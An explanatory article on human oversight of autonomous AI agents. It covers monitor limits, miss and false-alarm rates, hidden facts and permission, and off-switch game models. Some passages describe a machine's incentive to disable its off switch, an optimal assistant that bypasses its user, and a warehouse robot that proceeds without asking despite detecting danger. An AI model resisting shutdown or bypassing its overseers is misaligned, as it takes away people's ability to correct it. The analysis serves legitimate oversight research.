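# Human Oversight of Autonomous Agents and the Limits of Automated Monitoring

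## What it means to supervise an autonomous agent

Human oversight of autonomous agents means watching, correcting and, when necessary, stopping software that acts on a person's behalf, for example by editing files, moving money or restarting machines. People have supervised automatic machinery in cockpits, power stations and factories for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three separate origins: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. Someone who supervises an AI agent today may fill all three roles at once, often while also being the user who wanted the job done.

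The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but having a person present doesn't guarantee effective oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a badly designed role can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

### Agents, supervisors and monitors

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that a large language model (the kind of AI that produces text and code) directs its own process and its use of tools. Supervision turns on whether anyone approves the steps, so an autonomous agent here means a system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it without needing approval for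 each one.

How much an agent can do is separate from how much it does alone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes an agent's action-space, the systems it can reach and the changes it can make to them, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to proceed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day unattended. People therefore choose how closely to supervise an agent, and the model's capability does not determine that choice.

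A supervisor is a person assigned to watch an agent's work who has the power, at least formally, to stop or change it. An automated monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that inspects an agent's actions and allows, blocks or flags them. A supervisor overrides an automated decision by cancelling or replacing it. An agent or a monitor escalates a decision by passing it to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, lists sensitive data, an irreversible operation, and a confidence score below some threshold as typical triggers for escalation.

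### A decision that breaks no rule

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to restart a company's idle servers. The agent reads the load figures, finds nine machines without traffic and queues a restart for each. The supervisor knows that a sales colleague has reserved the sixth for a client demonstration in an hour. That server looks idle because the demonstration has not begun, but the supervisor also knows that the colleague has already loaded the client's data into its memory, and a restart would wipe that data.

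No written rule forbids this restart. If the instruction is read literally, the machine is within the scope of authorisation (the actions and targets that a user's instruction permits). None of the typical escalation triggers applies either, because a restart is routine, the agent touches no sensitive file, and the load figures are clear. Still, anyone who knew about the demonstration would have stopped the restart. It is therefore an unsuitable decision, meaning one that an informed and responsible person would not have allowed in the circumstances, whether or not it broke a written rule.

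"Informed" has to mean informed at the time of the decision. If the client cancels ten minutes later, the restart does no harm but was still unsuitable. Restarting another of the nine machines was suitable even if it fails to come back because of a fault nobody could have known about. Informed people can also disagree, which makes unsuitable decisions difficult to count. A second supervisor, for example, might think the data quick enough to reload that the first restart was suitable.

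### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) divide supervision into control and oversight. Control is operational and comes before or during an action. Engineers limit the agent's permissions, or a person stands ready to stop it. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or comes after the event, and it often works by detecting failures, repairing damage and giving people reasons to prevent further failures. The distinction comes partly from research on company boards, in which control includes the capacity to start or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do.

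A tag that locks reserved machines against restarts is a form of control, and so is requiring a person to confirm each restart. A Friday meeting that reviews the week's restarts is oversight. People at the meeting may learn that a demonstration failed and decide to introduce the tag, but it is too late to prevent that failure. As Manheim and Homewood point out, any oversight that aims at prevention must act through some form of control.

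The border between oversight and control depends on how one defines the system. In their example, a quality inspector works at the end of a production line. The inspector oversees the line if the two count as separate systems, but is a control inside it if they count as one. Most of the literature does not distinguish between the two terms. Mitchell and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues, for example, use "human oversight" to cover both monitoring and intervention. When a study finds that oversight worked or failed, it is therefore worth checking what the person could do, and when.

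Supervisors can be involved in an agent's actions to different degrees. The European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) named human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches, and later writers have added finer scales. The closest supervision requires approval of each action, so the agent stops before every restart and waits for permission. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around agents, the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The sixth server is safest under this arrangement, provided that the supervisor is still reading the requests by the sixth one. Many users are not, because of approval fatigue, the decline of attention in a person who must approve many requests, most of them harmless. Long tasks also rule this method out. *The 2026 Singapore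 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions.

A supervisor who is "on the loop" watches the agent work and can step in. How well this works depends heavily on speed. If a restart begins two seconds after its line appears on the screen, the supervisor has two seconds to recognise the machine's name, recall the booking and press the button. Manheim and Homewood call it a speed mismatch when harm occurs before a person can understand and react.

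In the loosest arrangement, people review overall results from logs, totals or samples after the agent has finished. This works for damage they can undo, such as a fraudulent bank transfer that the bank can still reverse, but it comes too late for other damage. A question from the agent can also come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, describes the exchange as "notification rather than control" if the agent asks after it has already committed an irreversible action.

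Supervision can also start before the agent begins work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who work with software agents. They found that the developers set limits and standing instructions in advance and draft plans with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its output. Before the work starts, a supervisor can tell the agent the missing fact, that the sixth server must be left alone until three o'clock, but only if the supervisor realises beforehand that it will matter.

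### Why the agent lacks the knowledge

*Agent-Native Applications* adopts the common design rule that routine work should run by itself and people should review the cases where their judgement would make a difference. This rule is hard to apply in the server example because the restart looks routine from all the information the agent has, and only the missing fact makes it a case for judgement. Situational knowledge means the facts, purposes and permissions that bear on a decision and that people on the spot know but the agent does not receive. An automated monitor that receives only the same load figures lacks this knowledge too. Agents lack it for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

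An agent often lacks information because nobody recorded it, as when a sales colleague mentions a booking in the corridor. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) draws mainly on interviews with 20 builders of coding agents, who reported that this is very common in software projects. One of them explained that some knowledge passes by word of mouth, so a newcomer must ask the developer why the code looks as it does, "but the model has no way to ask". People also leave out what seems too obvious to write down. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about having to instruct an agent to write in Python, which the developer had thought obvious. Some knowledge is hardly verbal at all. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room with data from the whole site. It gave less control than the company expected,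 because experienced operators no longer walked around the plant, where a new smell or a changed sound had helped them anticipate trouble.

In other cases a record exists, but the agent has no connection to it. The booking is in the sales team's calendar, while the agent reads only load figures. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), a position paper on decisions in manufacturing, describes organisational knowledge as scattered across software systems, staff expertise and documents written for human readers. Shaw distinguishes tacit context, which nobody has documented, from implicit context, which one could in principle infer from other information. A tool that pieces together a project's reasoning from notes and conversations can recover implicit context, but only with access to all the internal discussions. A missing connection is the easiest of the four reasons to address, since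 engineers can connect the agent to the calendar.

Sometimes agents should not have the relevant information, because someone has withheld it on purpose. The client's name may be confidential, and the security team may have closed the sales calendar to all agents. IMDA lists access controls that limit what an agent may see among the standard protections, and Feng and colleagues give sign-in credentials as an example of information that only the user holds. Opening the calendar would save the demonstration, but a faulty or hijacked agent could then leak more. An organisation that keeps the calendar closed needs a person, or a narrower signal such as a bare "do not touch" tag, to convey what the agent must not do without revealing the secret.

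The last reason, unlike the others, is that nobody has decided yet. Suppose the maintenance team wants the server patched today, the sales team wants it left alone, and their manager has not ruled. No database could contain the answer, but people on the spot know that the matter is open and who may settle it. The agent builders in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* encountered the same problem in programming. Agents turned half-formed requirements into large amounts of plausible code, which fixed one interpretation before the developer had decided what they wanted.

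Some of those teams configure their agents to pause when required knowledge is missing, so that a developer can find the colleague who has it. In the survey that followed the interviews, with 80 valid responses, 83.5 per cent rated this practice effective. However, the respondents were rating their own trade's methods, and the practice works only if the agent can detect that knowledge is missing. An agent may be able to detect half-formed requirements, but a server that shows no traffic gives it no sign that anything is missing.

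### Knowing a fact and having it in mind

Situational knowledge differs from situation awareness, a term from research on pilots and plant operators for a person's current grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A supervisor can lose situation awareness while the knowledge is still recorded elsewhere. Someone who read the booking on Monday may have forgotten it by Thursday, or may be watching a dozen agents and fail to notice that the sixth server is next in the queue, even though the booking is still in the calendar. A supervisor can also follow every step the agent takes without ever having heard of the demonstration.

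Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring that help distinguish these failures. The relevant information must be available to the person, who must then detect it and interpret it correctly. A missing booking is a failure of availability, while overlooking a booking is a failure of detection, and remembering it without connecting it to the restart is a failure of interpretation. Mitchell and colleagues describe how lapses in detection and interpretation arise when people turn from active participants into passive processors of information. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence, adds to these lapses.

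Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, does not accept the concept of situation awareness. He has argued that investigators construct a "loss of situation awareness" after an accident. Manheim and Homewood reject that view because any oversight requires the supervisor to understand the situation. But they agree with Dekker that organisations blame complacent operators when they ought to admit that their safety and production goals conflict.

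### Counting misses and false alarms

Any reviewer, human or automated, can err by approving an unsuitable action or by blocking a suitable one. In a hypothetical month, an agent proposes 1,000 restarts, 20 of which are unsuitable.

| | Blocked or flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable restarts | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Suitable restarts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

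The miss rate is the share of unsuitable actions that the reviewer lets through, here 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of suitable actions that the reviewer blocks or flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5 per cent. Many papers call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. Neither means much alone, because a reviewer who blocks everything never misses, while one who approves everything never raises a false alarm and is right 98 per cent of the time. Because unsuitable restarts are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means that 49 of the 64 interventions, about three in four, were unnecessary.

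Protection also depends on more than a low miss rate. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure. If the reviewer in the table inspects 60 per cent of restarts, catches 75 per cent of the unsuitable ones among them and acts in time on 80 per cent of those, the product is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.36, so nearly two thirds of the unsuitable restarts still cause damage.

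The table also depends on who labels each restart as suitable or unsuitable. A labeller who sees only load figures will enter the sixth server as suitable. Suppose ten of the 931 restarts in that cell were unsuitable for reasons known only to people on site. The reviewer has then missed 15 of 30 unsuitable restarts, so the true miss rate is 50 per cent, while the published rate remains 25 per cent.

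Supervising an autonomous agent raises three questions. Which unsuitable decisions can automated monitors catch with the information they receive? What do people add, if they may know a fact the monitor lacks and still fail to use it? Given those answers, what design, training and authority does the supervisor's role require?

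## Why a monitor cannot act on facts it does not receive

Suppose that the sixth and seventh servers in the restart example send the monitor the same load figures. A client demonstration depends on the sixth, but nothing depends on the seventh. A monitor that receives only load figures has no basis for blocking one restart and allowing the other. A more capable monitor, given the same figures, would have no basis either.

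### Two cases that look the same

A monitor is a rule that takes the information it receives and returns a verdict, either allow or block. If two cases give it the same information, it returns the same verdict for both. Here the monitor receives the load figures but not whether someone needs the machine left alone. If two restarts have the same load figures, but that missing fact makes one harmful and the other harmless, the verdict must be wrong for one of them. Allowing both misses the harmful restart, and blocking both raises a false alarm on the harmless one.

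Randomising does not help. Suppose the monitor blocks cases of this kind with probability q. The random draw is independent of U, so on average the monitor blocks a share q of both the harmful and the harmless cases. For these cases, its miss rate is 1 − q and its false-alarm rate is q, which add up to 1 for any q. Raising q therefore reduces misses only by increasing false alarms, whereas a reviewer who knows U could bring both rates to zero.

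Adding a second monitor with the same inputs fails for a similar reason. Whether the company blocks a restart when either monitor objects or only when both do, the combined rule still receives X but not U. A second monitor may still be worth having, because real monitors make mistakes about things that X does show, and two monitors may make different mistakes.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply similar reasoning to a subtler case. A scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but the reason a slot is busy, such as a confidential interview, must not influence which free slots it offers. Every message it sends can look proper. The leak shows only when someone compares two runs in which the same slots are free but the reasons for the busy slots differ. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never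 raises a false alarm catches none of these leaks. They also tested nine language models on a constructed example. The models approved nearly every action when they screened the actions one by one, but the same models flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

### What the missing fact costs

Suppose 100 proposed actions are alike in X, and 10 of them are harmful. Each good action gains 1 unit, each harmful one loses 20, and each human review subtracts 0.3.

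| Policy | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 90 − (10 × 20) | −110 |
| Block everything | no gains, no losses | 0 |
| Review everything, catch all ten | 90 − (100 × 0.3) | +60 |
| Review everything, catch one in ten | 90 − (9 × 20) − (100 × 0.3) | −120 |

A monitor that sees only X can do no better than block everything. Allowing a random half, for instance, loses 55 units on average. Knowing U is therefore worth up to 60 units here, after subtracting the units lost to reviews.

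A reviewer who catches only one harmful action in ten leaves the company worse off than if it had allowed everything without review, because the catch saves 20 and the reviews cost 30. If the reviewer raises no false alarms and catches a share c of the harmful actions, the result is 90 − 200(1 − c) − 30, or 200c − 140. This is better than allowing everything if c is above 15 per cent, and better than blocking everything if c is above 70 per cent. Catching half gives a result of −40, which is a large improvement if the company would otherwise allow every action, but a waste of money if it would otherwise block them all. If the reviewer also blocks a tenth of the good actions by mistake, c must exceed 74.5 per cent for review to be better than blocking everything.

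All of this assumes that the reviewer can see U. A reviewer who sees only the load figures has no more information than the monitor, and the review still subtracts 30 units per hundred actions. Human review is not always worthwhile even when the reviewer can see U. If only one action in the hundred were harmful, allowing everything would yield 79 units, while a perfect reviewer would yield 69.

### Cases that look alike to a whole class of models

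Inputs are rarely identical, since two load figures will usually differ somewhere after the decimal point. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extends the argument to inputs that are only similar. It starts with two patients who have identical chest X-rays. A physician who can tell which of them has a collapsed lung must know something that is not in the image, perhaps from examining the patients. Real X-rays are never identical, so the paper replaces identity with a looser condition called algorithmic indistinguishability.

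The definition starts from a class F of models that one could realistically use, and an outcome Y to predict. A group S of cases is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. When α is small, the predictions of every model in the class track the outcome only slightly, if at all, within the group. The models may still be very good at sorting cases into groups.

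We can divide all cases into such groups and, within each group, fit a straight line that predicts outcomes from a person's predictions. Alur and colleagues prove that this line's squared error is lower than that of any model in F by at least four times the squared covariance between the person's predictions and the outcome, minus 2α. If the person's predictions don't covary with the outcome in a group, the line is flat, so they don't affect its output. The same idea gives a statistical test of whether experts add information.

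One study compared eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at diagnosing atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But on 148 of the images (29.6 per cent), all eight algorithms reported the condition, so they detected every patient who had it and cleared none of those who did not. On the same images, one radiologist detected 84.0 per cent of the patients who had the condition and correctly cleared 42.9 per cent of those who did not.

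This is weaker evidence for hidden facts than it first appears, because the radiologists saw only the X-ray. They must have found something in it that eight particular algorithms had missed, and a better algorithm might find it too. The reference diagnosis was also a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may favour the way radiologists read images. A second experiment provides better evidence. People saw whole photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded, while the algorithms received only 33 features taken from each photograph. One predictor, built to extract what shallow decision trees can learn from those features, was right 72.2 per cent of the time, against 67.3 per cent for the best-performing set of people. But among photographs that the predictor scored alike, people's guesses still correlated with the outcome.

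### Hayek on knowledge of time and place

The formal argument assumes a gap between X and what people know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to expect such gaps while arguing against proposals for a central board to plan an economy. He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". Somebody knows that a machine is not fully used, or that there is surplus stock to draw on, and a shipper earns a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. A central board would receive such knowledge as statistics, which lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details. Those details may be decisive for a particular choice, so Hayek wanted to leave the choices that depend on them to the "man on the spot".

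A load figure is a statistic of this kind, and it groups the sixth server with the seventh as idle. In 1945, only people nearby would have noticed Hayek's underused machine, but a monitor can now detect one from anywhere. In the server example, the knowledge that the machine only looks underused is still local.

Hayek thought that people on the spot need more than local knowledge to decide well. They also need enough outside information to fit their decisions into the larger system, and in a market they get much of it from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its users can economise without knowing why. A supervisor needs outside information too. Someone who knows about the demonstration but not that the restart would install an urgent security patch may protect the client's data but expose the rest of the company.

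### Why permission differs from fact

The booking on the sixth server exists whether or not anyone tells the monitor, but some permissions do not exist until a person gives them. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) uses the example of someone who asks to borrow a car to reach the airport. The borrower has an obligation not to take the car until the owner's consent removes it. According to *Consent and Normativity*, philosophers and the general public almost universally accept that valid consent can make a previously impermissible act permissible.

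Suppose a model learns that a car owner lends the car to 95 of every 100 friends who ask. That is good evidence of how the owner will answer the next friend. But even if the model predicts the answer correctly, there is no consent for it to detect until the owner decides, and the owner may refuse for a poor reason or for none.

Some philosophers hold that an owner can consent just by deciding to privately, while others require the owner to communicate the decision, or at least try to. A log might capture consent that has to be communicated, but if a private decision is enough, consent can exist without any trace, like other facts the monitor does not receive. On both views, consent has to come from the person who holds the right.

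*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a user who authorises an assistant agent to pay a holding deposit on a flat and send the required application documents. After the agent pays, the letting agency's agent demands a complete bank history and biometric identification. A monitor correctly finds that the demand exceeds what the user authorised and stops the process, so the user loses the deposit. The user might have preferred to negotiate, or to hand over the extra data and save the money. Reading the records more closely would not reveal permission to do that, because the user has never considered the question.

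Bhatia and Neuman distinguish following rules from following the user's intention. Software can check both before and after a payment that it is within its limit. They argue that software can only estimate the user's intention, and that nobody can confirm the estimate later, because feedback also reflects how things turned out and what the user is willing to tolerate. This seems too strict for many practical purposes, since a user's immediate objection to the release of a bank history is usually enough to count the release as a mistake. They are more convincing when they argue that the records agents pass to one another preserve what a person authorised but not how well a specific action fits it.

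People can also grant permission in advance. The user could have told the assistant to share bank records whenever a deposit was at stake, or given it authority to decide such questions. The permission would still have come from the user, and it would be on record, so a monitor could check it.

### What no finite record can settle

A different limit comes from runtime verification, a field in which software monitors check a running program's behaviour against a formal requirement. The monitor must judge a run that has not finished. If the requirement is that an agent never restarts a reserved server, a single such restart refutes it, but the monitor cannot confirm it while the agent keeps running. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) states the general result that a monitor can detect violations of an "always" property but can never establish that the property holds. For a requirement that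 a backup eventually finishes, one completed backup is enough to confirm it, but no finite wait can refute it.

For some requirements, a finite record can show neither that the requirement holds nor that it has been violated. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the example that every request is eventually acknowledged. Any log, however long, could continue with requests that nobody ever acknowledges, which would violate the requirement, or with every request being acknowledged, which would satisfy it. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for this property.

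A human supervisor who reads the same log can't settle it either. The usual solution is to change the requirement. If someone must acknowledge every request within an hour, a time-stamped log can show a breach. Observing more than one run can also help. *If At First You Don't Succeed* describes properties whose violation is visible when two runs are considered together, much as with the scheduling assistant.

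### When a human-set bound improves an algorithm

People can set a bound in advance, which lets them use what they know without reviewing every action. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) examines when this helps. In its example, an algorithm recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon. The station manager knows that a rival around the corner charges $4.80, so he or she caps the price at $5.00. The station then charges the lower of the recommendation and the cap.

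The cap has an effect only when the algorithm recommends a price above it, so its benefit is the average reduction in loss over those occasions. If the cap is never below the best price, it cannot make the decision worse. A cap that is too low lowers good recommendations, and a very high one does almost nothing. The best fixed cap would equal the best price, with no safety margin, but the manager doesn't know the best price.

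A human-set cap may also become less useful as the algorithm gets more data. Suppose the algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging n observations, each with variance σ², and a person sets a cap without looking at the data. Chen and colleagues show that the cap helps if its mean squared error when it is too low is at most σ²/(2n). If the standard deviation is 10, that allows a typical error of 1 unit with 50 observations, but only 0.1 with 5,000. People's guesses do not usually improve that fast, so with ample data a human-set cap usually adds nothing.

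They identify three exceptions, in which a bound can help no matter how much data there is. The algorithm may lack relevant knowledge such as a rival's price, it may assume the wrong relationship between price and demand, or its data may contain errors. Only the rival's price is a hidden fact in the sense of U. When the algorithm doesn't know that price, matching a cheaper rival raises revenue under their model's assumptions, as long as the rival's price is not too far below the competitive equilibrium. An instruction to leave the sixth server alone until three o'clock is the same kind of bound, and it works because it supplies a fact that more load data would not.

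### Proxies, better models and more inputs

One objection is that X often contains traces of U. For example, a monitor that also receives memory readings might detect that the sixth server is holding the client's data. In the earlier example of 100 actions, a high memory reading might flag 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 9 of the 90 good ones. A monitor that blocks those 17 and allows the other 83 would earn 81 − 40 = 41 units without human review. A perfect reviewer of all 100 actions would still earn 60, but that is only 19 more than the monitor earns alone, so the memory reading reduces the value the reviewer adds by about two thirds. The original argument still applies to the two harmful actions left among the 83.

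Better models also infer more from the same inputs. This is a good answer to the X-ray result, where the radiologists had no private information. It does not remove the limit, because even a perfect model of X can only give the correct probability of harm given X. If that probability is 10 per cent, the model can be exactly right and still be unable to identify the ten harmful actions in a hundred. It may find out by asking a colleague, but the answer is a new input.

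The most serious objection is that organisations can keep adding inputs. Pandey and colleagues rank monitors by how much they see, from almost nothing to matters such as consent and delegated authority, and monitors at each higher level can detect further kinds of violation. Waiting can also supply facts. *Kairos* (2026) describes a design for a monitor outside the agent that can delay its decision as long as it decides before the action's effect becomes irreversible. A monitor that held the restart for an hour would see the demonstration's traffic begin.

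Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make this objection to Hayek in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI converts local knowledge into data that a headquarters can store, copy and process, which weakens the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. An early example is the cookie chain Mrs. Fields, which in the 1980s used a central computer system to direct shops on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people keep an advantage in rare situations and in reading faces and voices, but expect it to shrink. Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters hold tacit knowledge too, so AI could equally pass that knowledge outwards and strengthen local decision-makers. AI could then help a supervisor get the outside information that Hayek's man on the spot lacks.

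Even where people can supply context, a longer list of standard inputs may be worth more. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) compares an algorithm that uses many fixed facts about a person with a human evaluator who sees fewer facts, chosen to serve that person best. If the person wants an accurate assessment and cannot tell beforehand which unusual facts matter, the algorithm generally does better on average. Under mild conditions, 14 facts in total are enough for this result when the algorithm sees 90 per cent of them and the human sees 10 per cent. The result can fail when the person knows which fact matters, as the sales colleague does. The paper also does not cover information that the algorithm cannot obtain at all.

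The hidden-fact argument therefore proves that a monitor, whatever its model, cannot distinguish cases that differ only in something it does not receive. It does not prove that people have a permanent advantage, because the monitor might later receive any particular fact, and the supervisor might never have heard it. Permission that nobody has yet given is a kind of exception, since no sensor can supply it. A person has to give it, even if a machine would have made the better choice.

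## Models of when an agent should defer to a person

An agent that lacks a fact can pass the decision to someone who may know it. Researchers have modelled that choice as a mathematical game, in which players choose among options with defined payoffs. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the simplest version and examines whether a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it cannot reach that goal while it is off.

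Their agent can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the agent off. The person knows what the action is worth, while the agent has only probabilities for its possible values. Both aim at the same payoff, which is the action's value to the person if it goes ahead and zero if it does not.

### When asking pays

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

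| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) | −2 |
| Stop | nothing happens | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) | +6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always judges correctly is never worse than either of the other two options. It is better than both whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or harmful. Its advantage over the next-best option is the smaller of what the good cases add to the action's average value (here 6) and what the harmful cases subtract from it (here 8).

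This gain depends entirely on the person's answer being related to the action's value. If the person answered by tossing a coin, the agent would act half the time and stop half the time, for an average value of −1 in this example. Choosing randomly between acting and stopping can never do better on average than always taking the better option.

The proof concerns uncertainty about what the person wants, but the same calculation applies when the agent lacks a fact. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an agent that knew the person's preferences exactly might lack "some key datum" and choose something the person knows to be disastrous. The booking on the sixth server is an example of such a fact.

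Real supervisors make mistakes. If the person errs at rate e in both directions, deferring yields 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. This beats stopping only while e is below about 0.43. In general, let A be the average contribution of the good cases and B the average cost of the harmful ones. Deferring is the best option when

e < min(A, B) / (A + B).

The limit is at most one half, which it reaches only when A and B are equal. If one is much larger than the other, the agent already has a good idea of what to do and should ask only a very accurate person. A penalty for each request lowers the limit further. With a penalty of 1 unit per request, the example's limit falls from 0.43 to 0.36.

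A supervisor may make one kind of error more often than the other. With a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, deferring yields 6 − 6f − 8m. Deferring to a supervisor who never blocks a good action but misses half the harmful ones still yields +2. Measuring how often real supervisors make each kind of error requires experiments on reviewers.

An agent that is certain of an action's value can only lose by deferring to a fallible person. If the action is certain to be worth 10, deferring to someone who blocks one good action in ten yields 9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

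They also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. The person approves an action worth u with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that if the agent's estimate of u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting for the person's decision is best exactly when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). For example, if σ = 10 and β = 5, the person approves an action worth −10 about 12 per cent of the time, and the agent should wait when μ is between −10 and +10. If β rises to 20, the person approves that action about 38 per cent of the time, and the agent should wait only when μ is between −2.5 and +2.5.

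This is a reasonable model of someone who struggles to tell two similar options apart, which is also how *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models human limits. This model fits poorly when the person lacks relevant knowledge. A supervisor who has never heard of the client demonstration will approve the restart however much the client's data is worth, so a constant error rate is probably the safer assumption in such cases.

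### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant does not know the version, but it has inspected the deletion code and knows whether it suits the old version (legacy code) or the new one (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

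| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 for a user on version 1.0, who refuses, and +2 for a user on version 2.0, who agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user gives the same answers and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best the pair can do without telling each other what they have seen, even though both want the same thing and the user reasons perfectly. If they could share that information, they would run only the two good combinations and get 8/4 = 2.

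The optimal assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the user. It does so when the code is legacy, because the only harm from a mistake is that the files are not deleted on version 2.0. Since the assistant asks only in the other case, a user who knows its policy can infer from a request that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues show that an optimal agent can defer less when the person knows more. In a variant with three versions and two types of code, the assistant asks about both types when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the full number, the optimal assistant asks about one type and runs the other without asking. The pair's payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 even though the assistant makes fewer requests.

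A limited channel from the agent to the person can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent knows which of three equally likely updates is due: database, website or email. The supervisor knows which systems are free, for which there are four equally likely possibilities.

| Free systems | Database update | Website update | Email update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database only | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Website only | −10 | +5 | −2 |
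| Email only | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| All three | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the agent asks only "May I run the update?", the supervisor can safely agree only when all three systems are free. Always asking then earns a total of 30 units across the twelve combinations. Running the email update without asking would earn 29, so the agent should always ask.

With two labels for its requests, the agent can use one for the database and the other for the website, and run the email update without asking, for a total of 39. If it also asks about email, that request must share a label with one of the others, so the supervisor can't tell those two apart and the total is at most 38. The agent should therefore ask less often with two labels than with one. With three labels, every request is clear, so the agent should again always ask, and the total is 43.

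Garber and colleagues explain that more information or more messages let the agent and the person reach new combinations of approvals and refusals. The best of these may have the agent wait for the person more often or less often. A design team that counts requests to measure how well an agent defers could therefore mistake an improvement for a fault.

### The warehouse robot that does not ask

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines a case in which the agent has seen a danger that the person has not. A "contextual bandit" is a series of separate decisions in which the action in one round does not change the physical situation in the next. Only the person knows how good or bad each outcome would be, and only the agent knows how likely each one is.

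A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors detect whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the operator cannot see from the floor. If the bracket is damaged, there is a 70 per cent chance that the stack topples (−1,000), a 20 per cent chance that the item falls (−700) and a 10 per cent chance of nothing notable (0), for an average of −840. If the bracket is sound, the retrieval is usually faster than normal and is worth +430 on average.

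The operator believes there is a 30 per cent chance of a damaged bracket, and so expects (0.7 × 430) − (0.3 × 840) = +49 from the retrieval. Because this is positive, the operator would approve the retrieval if asked. Asking would lose time worth 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking, although its sensors have detected the damaged bracket.

The robot and the operator have both calculated correctly from what they know. The failure arises because the operator does not treat a request as evidence. If both instead understand a protocol in which the robot asks only when it has detected damage, a request raises the operator's estimate of the danger from 30 per cent to certainty, and an operator with these values stops the retrieval.

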